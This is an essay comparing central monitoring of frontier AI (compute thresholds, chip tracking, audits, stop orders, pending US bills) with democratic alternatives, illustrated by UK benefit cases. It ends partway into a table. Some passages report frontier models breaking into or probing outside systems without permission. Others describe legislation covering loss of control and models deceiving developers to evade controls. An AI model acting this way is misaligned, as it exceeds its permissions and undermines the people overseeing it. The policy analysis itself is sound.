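# Democratic alternatives to centralised AI governance: community-governed open source, data minimisation, public oversight and rights against automated decisions

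## Two approaches to governing AI and the terms they use

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and working practices that societies use to decide who may build AI systems, who may use them and what happens when they cause harm. Proposals for it fall roughly into two groups. One makes a public authority responsible for monitoring the companies that build the most powerful models and gives it the power to restrain them. The other spreads control among developers who run projects together, citizens who inspect the software their government uses and individuals who can contest automated decisions about them. The two groups address different harms, as two recent British cases show.

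### A stopped benefit and a hacked department

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which parents can lose if they move abroad. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC rolled out a scheme in 2025 that compared its list of claimants with Home Office travel records. It opened an enquiry when the records suggested that a parent had left the country for good, and in thousands of cases it stopped the money without warning. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in this first rollout. It confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot.

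The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* traced some of the errors to airline bookings that nobody had used. GB News' *HMRC warning* quoted a childminder in East Yorkshire who lost her payments although she has no passport and had booked no flight. The National Audit Office's announcement of its audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, reported that over 8,000 eligible claimants were suspended without warning, while The Detail counted more than 17,000 families wrongly suspended. The rollout also saved £60 million in fraud and error, and HMRC began to fix the process within weeks.

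Comparing two databases doesn't require advanced AI, but benefit offices are moving on to tools that use it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most other British benefits, is testing an AI model that picks out claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department told the press that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

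A week after that report, on 26 November 2026, a cyberattack hit the DWP, and officials took its online welfare and pension services down as a precaution. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee the attack was AI-enabled, but did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Burnham also cited a warning from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, that AI could advance faster than humans can control it.

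The childminder knows which agency harmed her. She needs notice, access to the evidence and an official with the power to restore her payments. A pensioner who cannot log in after a cyberattack has no decision to appeal. The attacker may be anonymous, and the developer of the attacker's tools may be in another country. Useful action has to come before the attack, either by keeping a dangerous model out of the attacker's hands or by securing the network. Keeping the model from attackers requires someone to know what it can do before it spreads.

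### Central monitoring and four democratic proposals

Central monitoring is governance in which one authority, or a few, collects information on AI development and can restrict it. It usually applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The authority needs a way to learn what companies are building, such as compulsory reports or its own tests, and a power to act when it finds something alarming, such as refusing a licence. James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) gives a hostile account of this approach. His examples include US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which obliged developers of models trained above certain compute thresholds to share technical information with the federal government, and the British taskforce that became part of the AI Security Institute.

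Community-governed open source combines open source AI with community governance. An open source AI model is published with the code, data information and legal permissions needed to use, study, modify and share it. A developer who publishes open weights releases only the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change the model without learning how it was made. Community governance means that the people who make, use or are affected by a resource set and enforce the rules for it. Many open projects lack community governance. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* contrasts the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, with Debian, a system built around that kernel. A "benevolent dictator for life" oversees the kernel, while Debian is run as a constitutional democracy.

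Data minimisation means collecting and using only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. A retention limit requires the holder to delete or anonymise the data after a set time, or once they have served their purpose. Both can prevent errors, because an agency cannot misread a record it does not have. Dunton (2026) explained in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC obtained the travel records through powers to share data between departments under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A strict purpose rule would have required HMRC to show that airline bookings were necessary for establishing where a parent lives, and reliable enough to do so. It might also have cost the Treasury some of the £60 million.

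Public oversight of algorithmic systems lets people outside an agency see what its software does and press for changes. An algorithm register is a public list of the systems an authority uses, with their purpose and data. An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely effects on people, made before or during its use. Some advocates would add the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The Child Benefit scheme received ordinary parliamentary oversight, after the damage had been done. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had insufficient governance and risk management and had not considered the impact on claimants. In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to welcome the findings and report what had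 happened since.

Rights against automated decisions belong to the individual. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or largely without human judgement. The rights typically let the person learn of the decision, ask for reasons, contest it and have a human review it. Their value depends on the quality of that review. Meaningful human review is review by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The DWP's assurance that staff will decide every case does not by itself establish whether they will review cases in this way or approve whatever the model produces.

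### Centralised, technocratic, monitoring-based

Political writing about AI often treats centralised, technocratic and monitoring-based governance as one idea. *The Open Future and its Enemies* (2026), published by FEPS, a centre-left think tank in Brussels, contrasts "the centralisation of enormous data power for the purposes of surveillance and control" with the separation of powers in a democracy. Centralisation and surveillance do often occur together, but the three terms describe different things. "Centralised" refers to how many hold power. "Technocratic" means that mainly experts and officials decide, with little direct say for the people affected. "Monitoring-based" refers to gathering information about what people do, a tool that a government might use instead of a tax, a flat ban or a right to sue.

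An arrangement can have any of these features without the others. The commission that regulates Arizona's electricity companies is a central authority and monitors them closely, but its members must win elections to keep their seats. Surveillance can also be decentralised. On a street where every household has a doorbell camera, dozens of owners record everyone who walks past, and none of them directs the rest. Similarly, when employers each track their own staff through handheld devices, as O’Sullivan describes in Amazon's warehouses, many workers are watched but no single body watches them all. Hospital ethics committees put experts in charge without centralising anything, since each committee rules only on its own hospital's research.

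The distinction is awkward for both camps. Journalists broke the Child Benefit story, but it took the National Audit Office, a single national body of expert auditors, to establish the official figures. Public oversight may therefore rely on an institution that is centralised, fairly technocratic and devoted to monitoring. The schemes its admirers fear differ in whom they monitor and to whom they answer.

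Of the three features, rule by experts has been debated the longest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry traces the case for it to Plato, who held that good government requires a wisdom most people lack and that politicians who must please the crowd will govern badly. The modern philosopher David Estlund discusses an objection that any test of expertise will tend to pick people of similar backgrounds, with the same biases. John Dewey made the more modest point that experts may know best how to solve a problem but still need the public to tell them where it lies. The Child Benefit case fits Dewey's point rather well. Matching two databases didn't require a public vote, but any parent who had missed a flight could have told HMRC that a booking record doesn't prove someone travelled.

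*Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) describes a technocratic approach that treats regulation as a balance between acceptable risk and economic benefit. This makes the choice look apolitical, so who bears the risk and who benefits are never decided democratically.

### What "democratic" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making marked by "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage" of the process. A collective decision is meant to bind every member of a group, which may be a state, a firm, a voluntary organisation or a transnational body. The equality may be as limited as one vote per person, or it may extend to the deliberation and coalition-building before the vote. The definition does not imply that democracy is good, so someone can accept it and still think democracy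 is the wrong method for a particular decision.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI, while granting that democracy is usually accompanied by human rights, the rule of law and institutional checks. Two of the four democratic proposals, data minimisation and rights against automated decisions, count as democratic only in that wider sense. A limit on how long data is kept is not in itself a collective decision. Neither is a claimant's right to have an official reconsider her case, which she may need against an administration that a majority elected. Central monitoring can satisfy the narrow definition if an elected legislature creates the monitor and can abolish it.

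"Democratising AI" is a looser phrase still. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings in common use, especially among AI companies. Democratising use means letting many people use the technology. Democratising development means letting many people help build it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits, which the Collective Intelligence Project broadens to "benefits", means sharing the gains. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind companies that signed it to donate a meaningful part of their profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including whether a model should exist and who may have it.

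Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, shows that people can be free to use a model without having a say in how it is governed. The company let anyone download the model, run it at home and modify it, subject to terms of use. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, warned against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending the release of models, not explaining who should make such an important decision. Stability AI made it alone. People who downloaded the model could adapt it without asking the company's permission, but neither they nor anyone else outside the company gained a vote on which pictures went into its training, whether it should be released or what the next version would do.

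The meanings can also conflict. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from an AI tool for drug discovery, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a real say, it might decide to restrict the tool, and democratic governance would then make its use less democratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, and they prefer the term "broad accessibility" when that is all people mean. This seems right, but it does not entitle a company or a regulator to announce a restriction and call it the public's choice. Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging how much power an organisation has actually handed over.

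### Who proposes the alternatives

The democratic proposals come from several movements that agree more on what they oppose than on what they propose. They include digital rights groups and scholars of the commons, meaning resources that a community owns and manages together. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that treating superintelligence as inevitable ranks it as a more urgent question than democratic governance. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) name four foundations for democratic AI: open source, public funding, democratic control and social ownership. Their list does not include retention limits or rights against automated decisions.

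Participatory design goes back to the 1970s, when Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed ways for workers to shape the machines entering their workplaces. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) aims to do the same for AI. O'Sullivan describes how unions elsewhere now bargain over algorithmic management and push for the right to audit workplace systems. He also describes Indigenous organisations, including the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, that treat data as a collective resource requiring collective consent.

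Few of these people advocate all four proposals together, and the proposals partly conflict. Collective consent includes the right to refuse publication, which open source licences do not readily accommodate. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that Kostakis and Tympas admire, collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days to train a model of the Māori language, then wrote its own licence to stop anyone using the data against the community. O'Sullivan's proposals also overlap with those of the other camp. He wants citizens' assemblies and publicly owned computing, but also proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research, and somebody would have to check compliance with both of these.

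By late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models can carry out long technical tasks, including software engineering and cyberattacks, with little human help. A small number of companies build them. Ojanen and colleagues attribute this concentration to the data and computing power that training requires. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers to taking part in training runs that cost more than a billion dollars, and work instead on systems that people build on top of such models. Kostakis and Tympas reply that small, specialised models can match large ones. That may well be true for a single language, but it does not change how the large models are governed. Concentration makes frontier development easier for an authority to monitor, because only a handful of companies are involved. The commons scholars see the concentration itself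 as the problem, which supervision alone would not solve.

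## Central monitoring of AI development

Frontier models are hard to train in secret because training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and months of running time, all of which leave traces that an authority can look for. In most designs for central monitoring, the authority therefore uses the amount of computation to decide which models deserve attention, then relies on some mix of compulsory reports, checks on who buys or rents chips, inspectors, licences and emergency powers.

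### Compute thresholds

Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists, but its developer can estimate how much computation the training will take. That makes computation a convenient trigger for special rules. For a standard language model the estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six.

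Apertus, an open model built by Swiss public institutions, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A model of this size stays just under the threshold, but would have exceeded it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. American legislators have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces that figure through recent state laws and an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act.

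The formula covers the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems, which can add a lot of ability with much less computation. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computation. A legislature can require developers to count these later stages, but computation at run time is harder to deal with. A model with 70 billion parameters uses roughly 140 billion operations for each token it produces. Its operator can let it reason for a million tokens about one problem, or run a thousand copies and keep the best answer. This often improves results without changing the training total. The model would have to generate about 45 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did.

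Thresholds also become outdated, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The FRONTIER Act, one of three bills before the US Congress, shows how awkward this is to write into law. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), which describes the July version, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The bill also adds tiers based on money. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and a "very large" one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. These tiers apply only to developers that have already passed 10^26, so they would not catch a dangerous model from a developer that had stayed below it. A threshold is a poor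 measure of danger, though it is defensible as a first filter for deciding which developers an authority should question.

### Following the chips

A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can fail to report, so a monitor needs information from someone else. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are the obvious candidates. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Like a bank opening an account, the provider establishes who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, and keeps the records. It also watches for orders approaching the threshold. It doesn't need to read the customer's data to do this, because it already measures computing time for billing. A determined customer could still split the work among several providers, hide behind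 a shell company or rent abroad, and the largest developers have their own data centres.

Monitoring privately owned hardware requires tracking the chips. The simplest method is a register of serial numbers and owners, backed by inspections. The register is reliable only if the chips are counted honestly. American senators doubted that they were in December 2026, when they questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that a customer called Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had "counted every one".

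Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner may have delayed it.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes two prototype techniques for checking how a chip is used, which its location does not reveal. With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed permit that states a computing budget and an expiry date, and it can check the permit without contacting anyone. With workload attestation, the hardware produces verifiable evidence of which model ran and how much computation it used. Together, the techniques could let an inspector confirm, without seeing the owner's code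 or data, that a data centre had stayed within its permit.

Monitoring tools are especially useful to rival governments, because neither would accept the other's word about a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill with a narrower aim, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

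### Reports, inspectors, licences and stop orders

To judge whether a finished model will help someone attack a power grid, the authority needs information from inside the company, which counting chips cannot provide. The July version of FRONTIER sets out in detail how the authority might get it. Large developers would publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an annual audit. Every developer above the compute threshold would report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds, of which only the first requires that someone has already suffered harm: actual catastrophic harm, theft of or unauthorised access to the model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

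The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Help with a weapon counts only if that help was not otherwise publicly available, which makes this a test of marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates beyond what existing tools already allow.

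Companies might report selectively, so all three bills would have outsiders check them. FRONTIER would require a very large developer to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would choose its verifier, as companies choose their financial auditors. Apparently to guard against this conflict of interest, the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. These evaluators would not depend on the developer's fees,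 but they would answer to whoever runs the government.

The bills differ most in how they treat a model that is ready for release. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before release. FRONTIER would instead let the Secretary of Commerce issue a stop order after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. If officials are slow or overworked, a licensing rule delays the release of harmless models, while a stop-order rule lets dangerous models stay on the market.

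SAFE AI, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three, combines government safety standards with a power to block release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months, a long time at the current pace of development.

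### Where the rules stand in late 2026

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before the US government turned against regulation. The EU continued to regulate, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is not a licensing system, because providers do not need the Commission's approval before release and ordinarily assess their own models.

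The United States has no comparable federal statute, but in practice its government has exercised tighter control over releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to show frontier models to the government before wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, states that the order imposed no licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August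 but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it.

California has had a transparency law for frontier AI for a year. In September 2026 it added state schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the transparency law to matter well beyond the state.

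The companies have also made promises. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to call for slower progress in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators what Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described as permanent access. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Four subscribers to AI services promptly sued, alleging that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of that suit, a statute would be a safer basis for a slowdown than an understanding among competitors.

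OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026) signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to maintain internal controls and oversight teams, hire external auditors and set up an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and those for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord itself remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

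None of the three bills is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities in the incoming Congress at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overcoming a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. So far SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none. SAFE AI's sponsors were still asking for comments when they published their outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

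### The argument for a central view

The case for central monitoring rests on the premise that some AI capabilities could cause mass harm. In June Amodei argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could endanger banks, infrastructure and national security, and that biological risks might soon follow. He sells the technology, so his warnings deserve some caution, but there is other evidence for them. In September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. These incidents fell far short of mass harm, but they make the premise well supported for cyberattacks. It remains more speculative for biology.

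An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University disputes this premise's focus on the model as the source of danger, arguing that harm comes from the interaction of technology, institutions and people. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences in New Orleans, although weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. By analogy, a regulator that tests only models will neglect hospitals running outdated software. This is a good argument for securing hospitals too, but a weaker one against testing models, because New Orleans did need better flood defences.

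The case for central monitoring also rests on the claim that few actors can build the most dangerous systems first. This is true for now because such systems are expensive to build, but those actors are not all in one country. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers, and US and EU inspectors have no power to enter their offices. Others will also catch up, so monitoring the leaders can only provide time, perhaps months, to repair software or prepare vaccines before the same ability becomes common. That is enough to support the case for monitoring, though its supporters sometimes write as if the leaders' advantage would last.

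The third premise is that some of the harm may be irreversible. HMRC can repay the money if it wrongly suspends a Child Benefit claim, but nobody can recall a new pathogen, or a stolen model once copies have spread. That is a reason to act before there is proof of harm. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei writes in his own essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who slows AI to prevent deaths has to account for the deaths that faster research might have prevented.

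If these premises hold, someone must spot the danger in advance. The public cannot, because developers use their strongest models internally before release, when no outside researcher can test them. Each company sees its own results and has commercial reasons not to disclose them. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. A voluntary scheme helps only with companies that wish to cooperate, since it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as a Just Security article on the June order put it.

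This makes a strong case for compulsory access and for a duty to share what inspectors find, but a weaker one for a single authority. Several inspectorates could pool their findings, provided that at least one of them could halt a release.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly useful balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic"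 condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals, no body can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes mass surveillance as one remedy if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. AI would screen live video and sound from the whole population and pass suspicious scenes to human reviewers. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers surveillance as an option to consider, with obvious dangers.

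Each step towards that conclusion is open to challenge. Governments can restrict some research and fund defences first, so technology need not advance in every direction at once. Bostrom's supporters can answer that rival states would hold back only if they could check on each other, which would require a milder form of monitoring. The means of destruction also may not become widely available. Controls on nuclear materials have worked tolerably well for decades, and similar controls might work for other dangerous technologies that depend on scarce equipment. Software is harder to contain because people can copy it at almost no cost.

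The premise about motives requires only that a few people want a catastrophe. Groups that use violence to win something can be deterred or bargained with, and those that want destruction for its own sake tend to be small and incompetent. But if one person in ten million wanted a catastrophe, there would be about 800 such people in the world. At present most would fail for lack of skill, which a capable AI model might supply.

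The claim that surveillance is the best response is the hardest to defend. A system that caught all 800 plotters and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would still flag 800,000 innocent people, a thousand for every plotter. The legal scholar Neil Richards has argued that people need intellectual privacy to form unconventional ideas, and that being watched pushes them towards the mainstream. This harm would occur even if the system made no mistakes and honest people ran it. A dishonest government could use the same cameras to make itself impossible to remove, which would itself be a catastrophe.

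### Narrow monitoring and its critics

Supporters of frontier monitoring reply that they want to inspect a few companies and large data centres rather than the population. Base rates make false alarms much less of a problem there. An authority watching a few hundred sites can investigate every alarm, and it does not need the chat logs that AI companies retain about their users. Workload attestation could further limit what the authority sees to a model's identity and a count of operations.

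This answers the objection as things stand, but monitoring may expand. Once an agency has equipment, staff and legal authority, it can easily extend them to a new purpose, and the weaknesses of compute thresholds give it a reason to do so. If a dangerous ability becomes cheap enough to run on rented machines, watching the largest data centres will reveal less and less, and officials will want to know what ordinary customers are doing. A statute that confined monitoring to large sites could at least require them to ask the legislature for wider powers, though the legislature could still agree.

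Critics on the left and right also worry that leading companies will turn the rules against their competitors. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* identifies provisions in the June order that could allow this. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the order covers, the government receives those models for 30 days, and developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The order does not define a trusted partner, so smaller firms must court officials to become one. OpenAI's position invites similar suspicion because, on the day of the order, it published a policy paper on frontier AI and one of its executives said the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated edition of that paper, shows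 how the paper's argument for new institutions depends on the prospect of AI speeding up its own development.

Exempting small firms is the usual response to the fear that rules will crush newcomers. The Office of Rep. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, defended the bill on the ground that obligations tied to large research budgets leave smaller innovators free to build. But spending thresholds don't stop big companies from using their influence to get weak rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He found it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Published criteria and evaluators whom the developers do not pay would do more to limit this influence.

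The objection to central monitoring with the most evidence in 2026 is that the state could abuse it. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was legitimate. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted, and no published rule would stop a president from approving one company's model and holding back a rival's. The think tank imagines the Republican National Committee receiving a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart waits. It still wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

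FRONTIER's expiring orders follow the same logic, and the July version would have made them the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, especially when the evidence is secret. But in 2026 the executive imposes controls without any statute, so a licensing or stop-order law could still reduce the government's discretion.

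A central monitor may also fail by missing a dangerous model, losing its secrets to a spy or falling under the control of people who do not want to look. Its existence may persuade everyone else to relax. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) favours a federal arrangement in which the public, the state and companies check one another and AI systems. Parts of this arrangement are already emerging. The Commission and California have separate powers, and according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills in Congress would now override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have. One proposal would have a citizens' assembly witness a slowdown. Overlapping monitors cost more and will sometimes disagree, but a developer would have to deceive all of them.

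Chandra and colleagues go furthest in separating the tools of monitoring from central control. In their model, the people affected by an AI agent decide whether its chips receive a permit. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so that broad support outweighs concentrated wealth. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single objector who gives 36 units scores 36, although the supporters gave only 20 in total. The agent may run, but only within a safety limit that participants cannot vote to raise. The scheme is meant for agents whose effects are reversible. Chandra and colleagues consider such a vote inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, and leave that decision to whoever certifies the limit.

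## Community-governed open source AI

Chandra and colleagues would let people vote on whether someone else's AI agent may run. Community governance would involve them earlier, in choosing the training data, writing the licence and deciding whether to release a model. Debian's developers have managed an operating system this way since the 1990s. This is harder with AI because training a large model takes expensive hardware as well as willing contributors.

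### Open weights, open source and community control

Anyone who downloads open weights can run and adapt them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source software, sets a stricter standard for open source AI. Its definition, quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025), lists four freedoms, the first of which is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, but need not release all the data.

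Neither standard covers who chooses a model's data, decides to release it, sets its licence or fixes its faults. Meta did all of this for Llama, the family of models it offered for download, and Stability AI did the same for Stable Diffusion. Meta did not disclose Llama's training data in full, and its licence required very large competitors to ask for permission.

Researchers at Swiss public institutions make most of the decisions about Apertus. They published the data, code and weights, and they issue the updates. Website owners can keep their pages out of the training data, but users have no vote. BLOOM is the most community-governed of the three models, because the volunteers of the BigScience workshop chose its data and wrote its licence. However, the licence forbids certain uses, so BLOOM fails the first of the OSI's freedoms and is not open source. The most open of the three models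 is not community-governed.

Kostakis and Tympas want governments that buy AI to adopt procurement rules that favour projects under democratic community control, rather than "open source" models that companies increasingly co-opt. A rule that required only an open source licence would not favour community-controlled projects.

### Shared pastures and shared files

Most arguments for community governance draw on Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who studied how people share pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She was answering the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued that herders sharing a pasture would overgraze it. Suppose ten herders share a field, and an extra cow is worth £100 to its owner but does £150 of damage to the grazing, spread evenly over all ten. The owner bears only £15 of the damage and so gains £85 by adding the cow. If all ten herders add a cow, each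 bears £150 of damage and loses £50 overall.

Hardin's argument seemed to leave only two remedies, dividing the field into private plots or putting the state in charge. Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in 2009, showed that the people who share a commons can also govern it themselves. Hardin had imagined a field open to everyone, but real commons usually belong to a definite group that makes its own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed nobody to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. Ostrom compared commons that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share.

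*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies AI projects by the resources they share (data, computing power, models, evaluation or energy) and by which of Ostrom's principles they follow. The principles apply differently to a supercomputer, which has limited hours to divide among teams, than to published weights, which people can copy without using them up.

| Ostrom's principle | A shared supercomputer | Published weights |
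|---|---|---|
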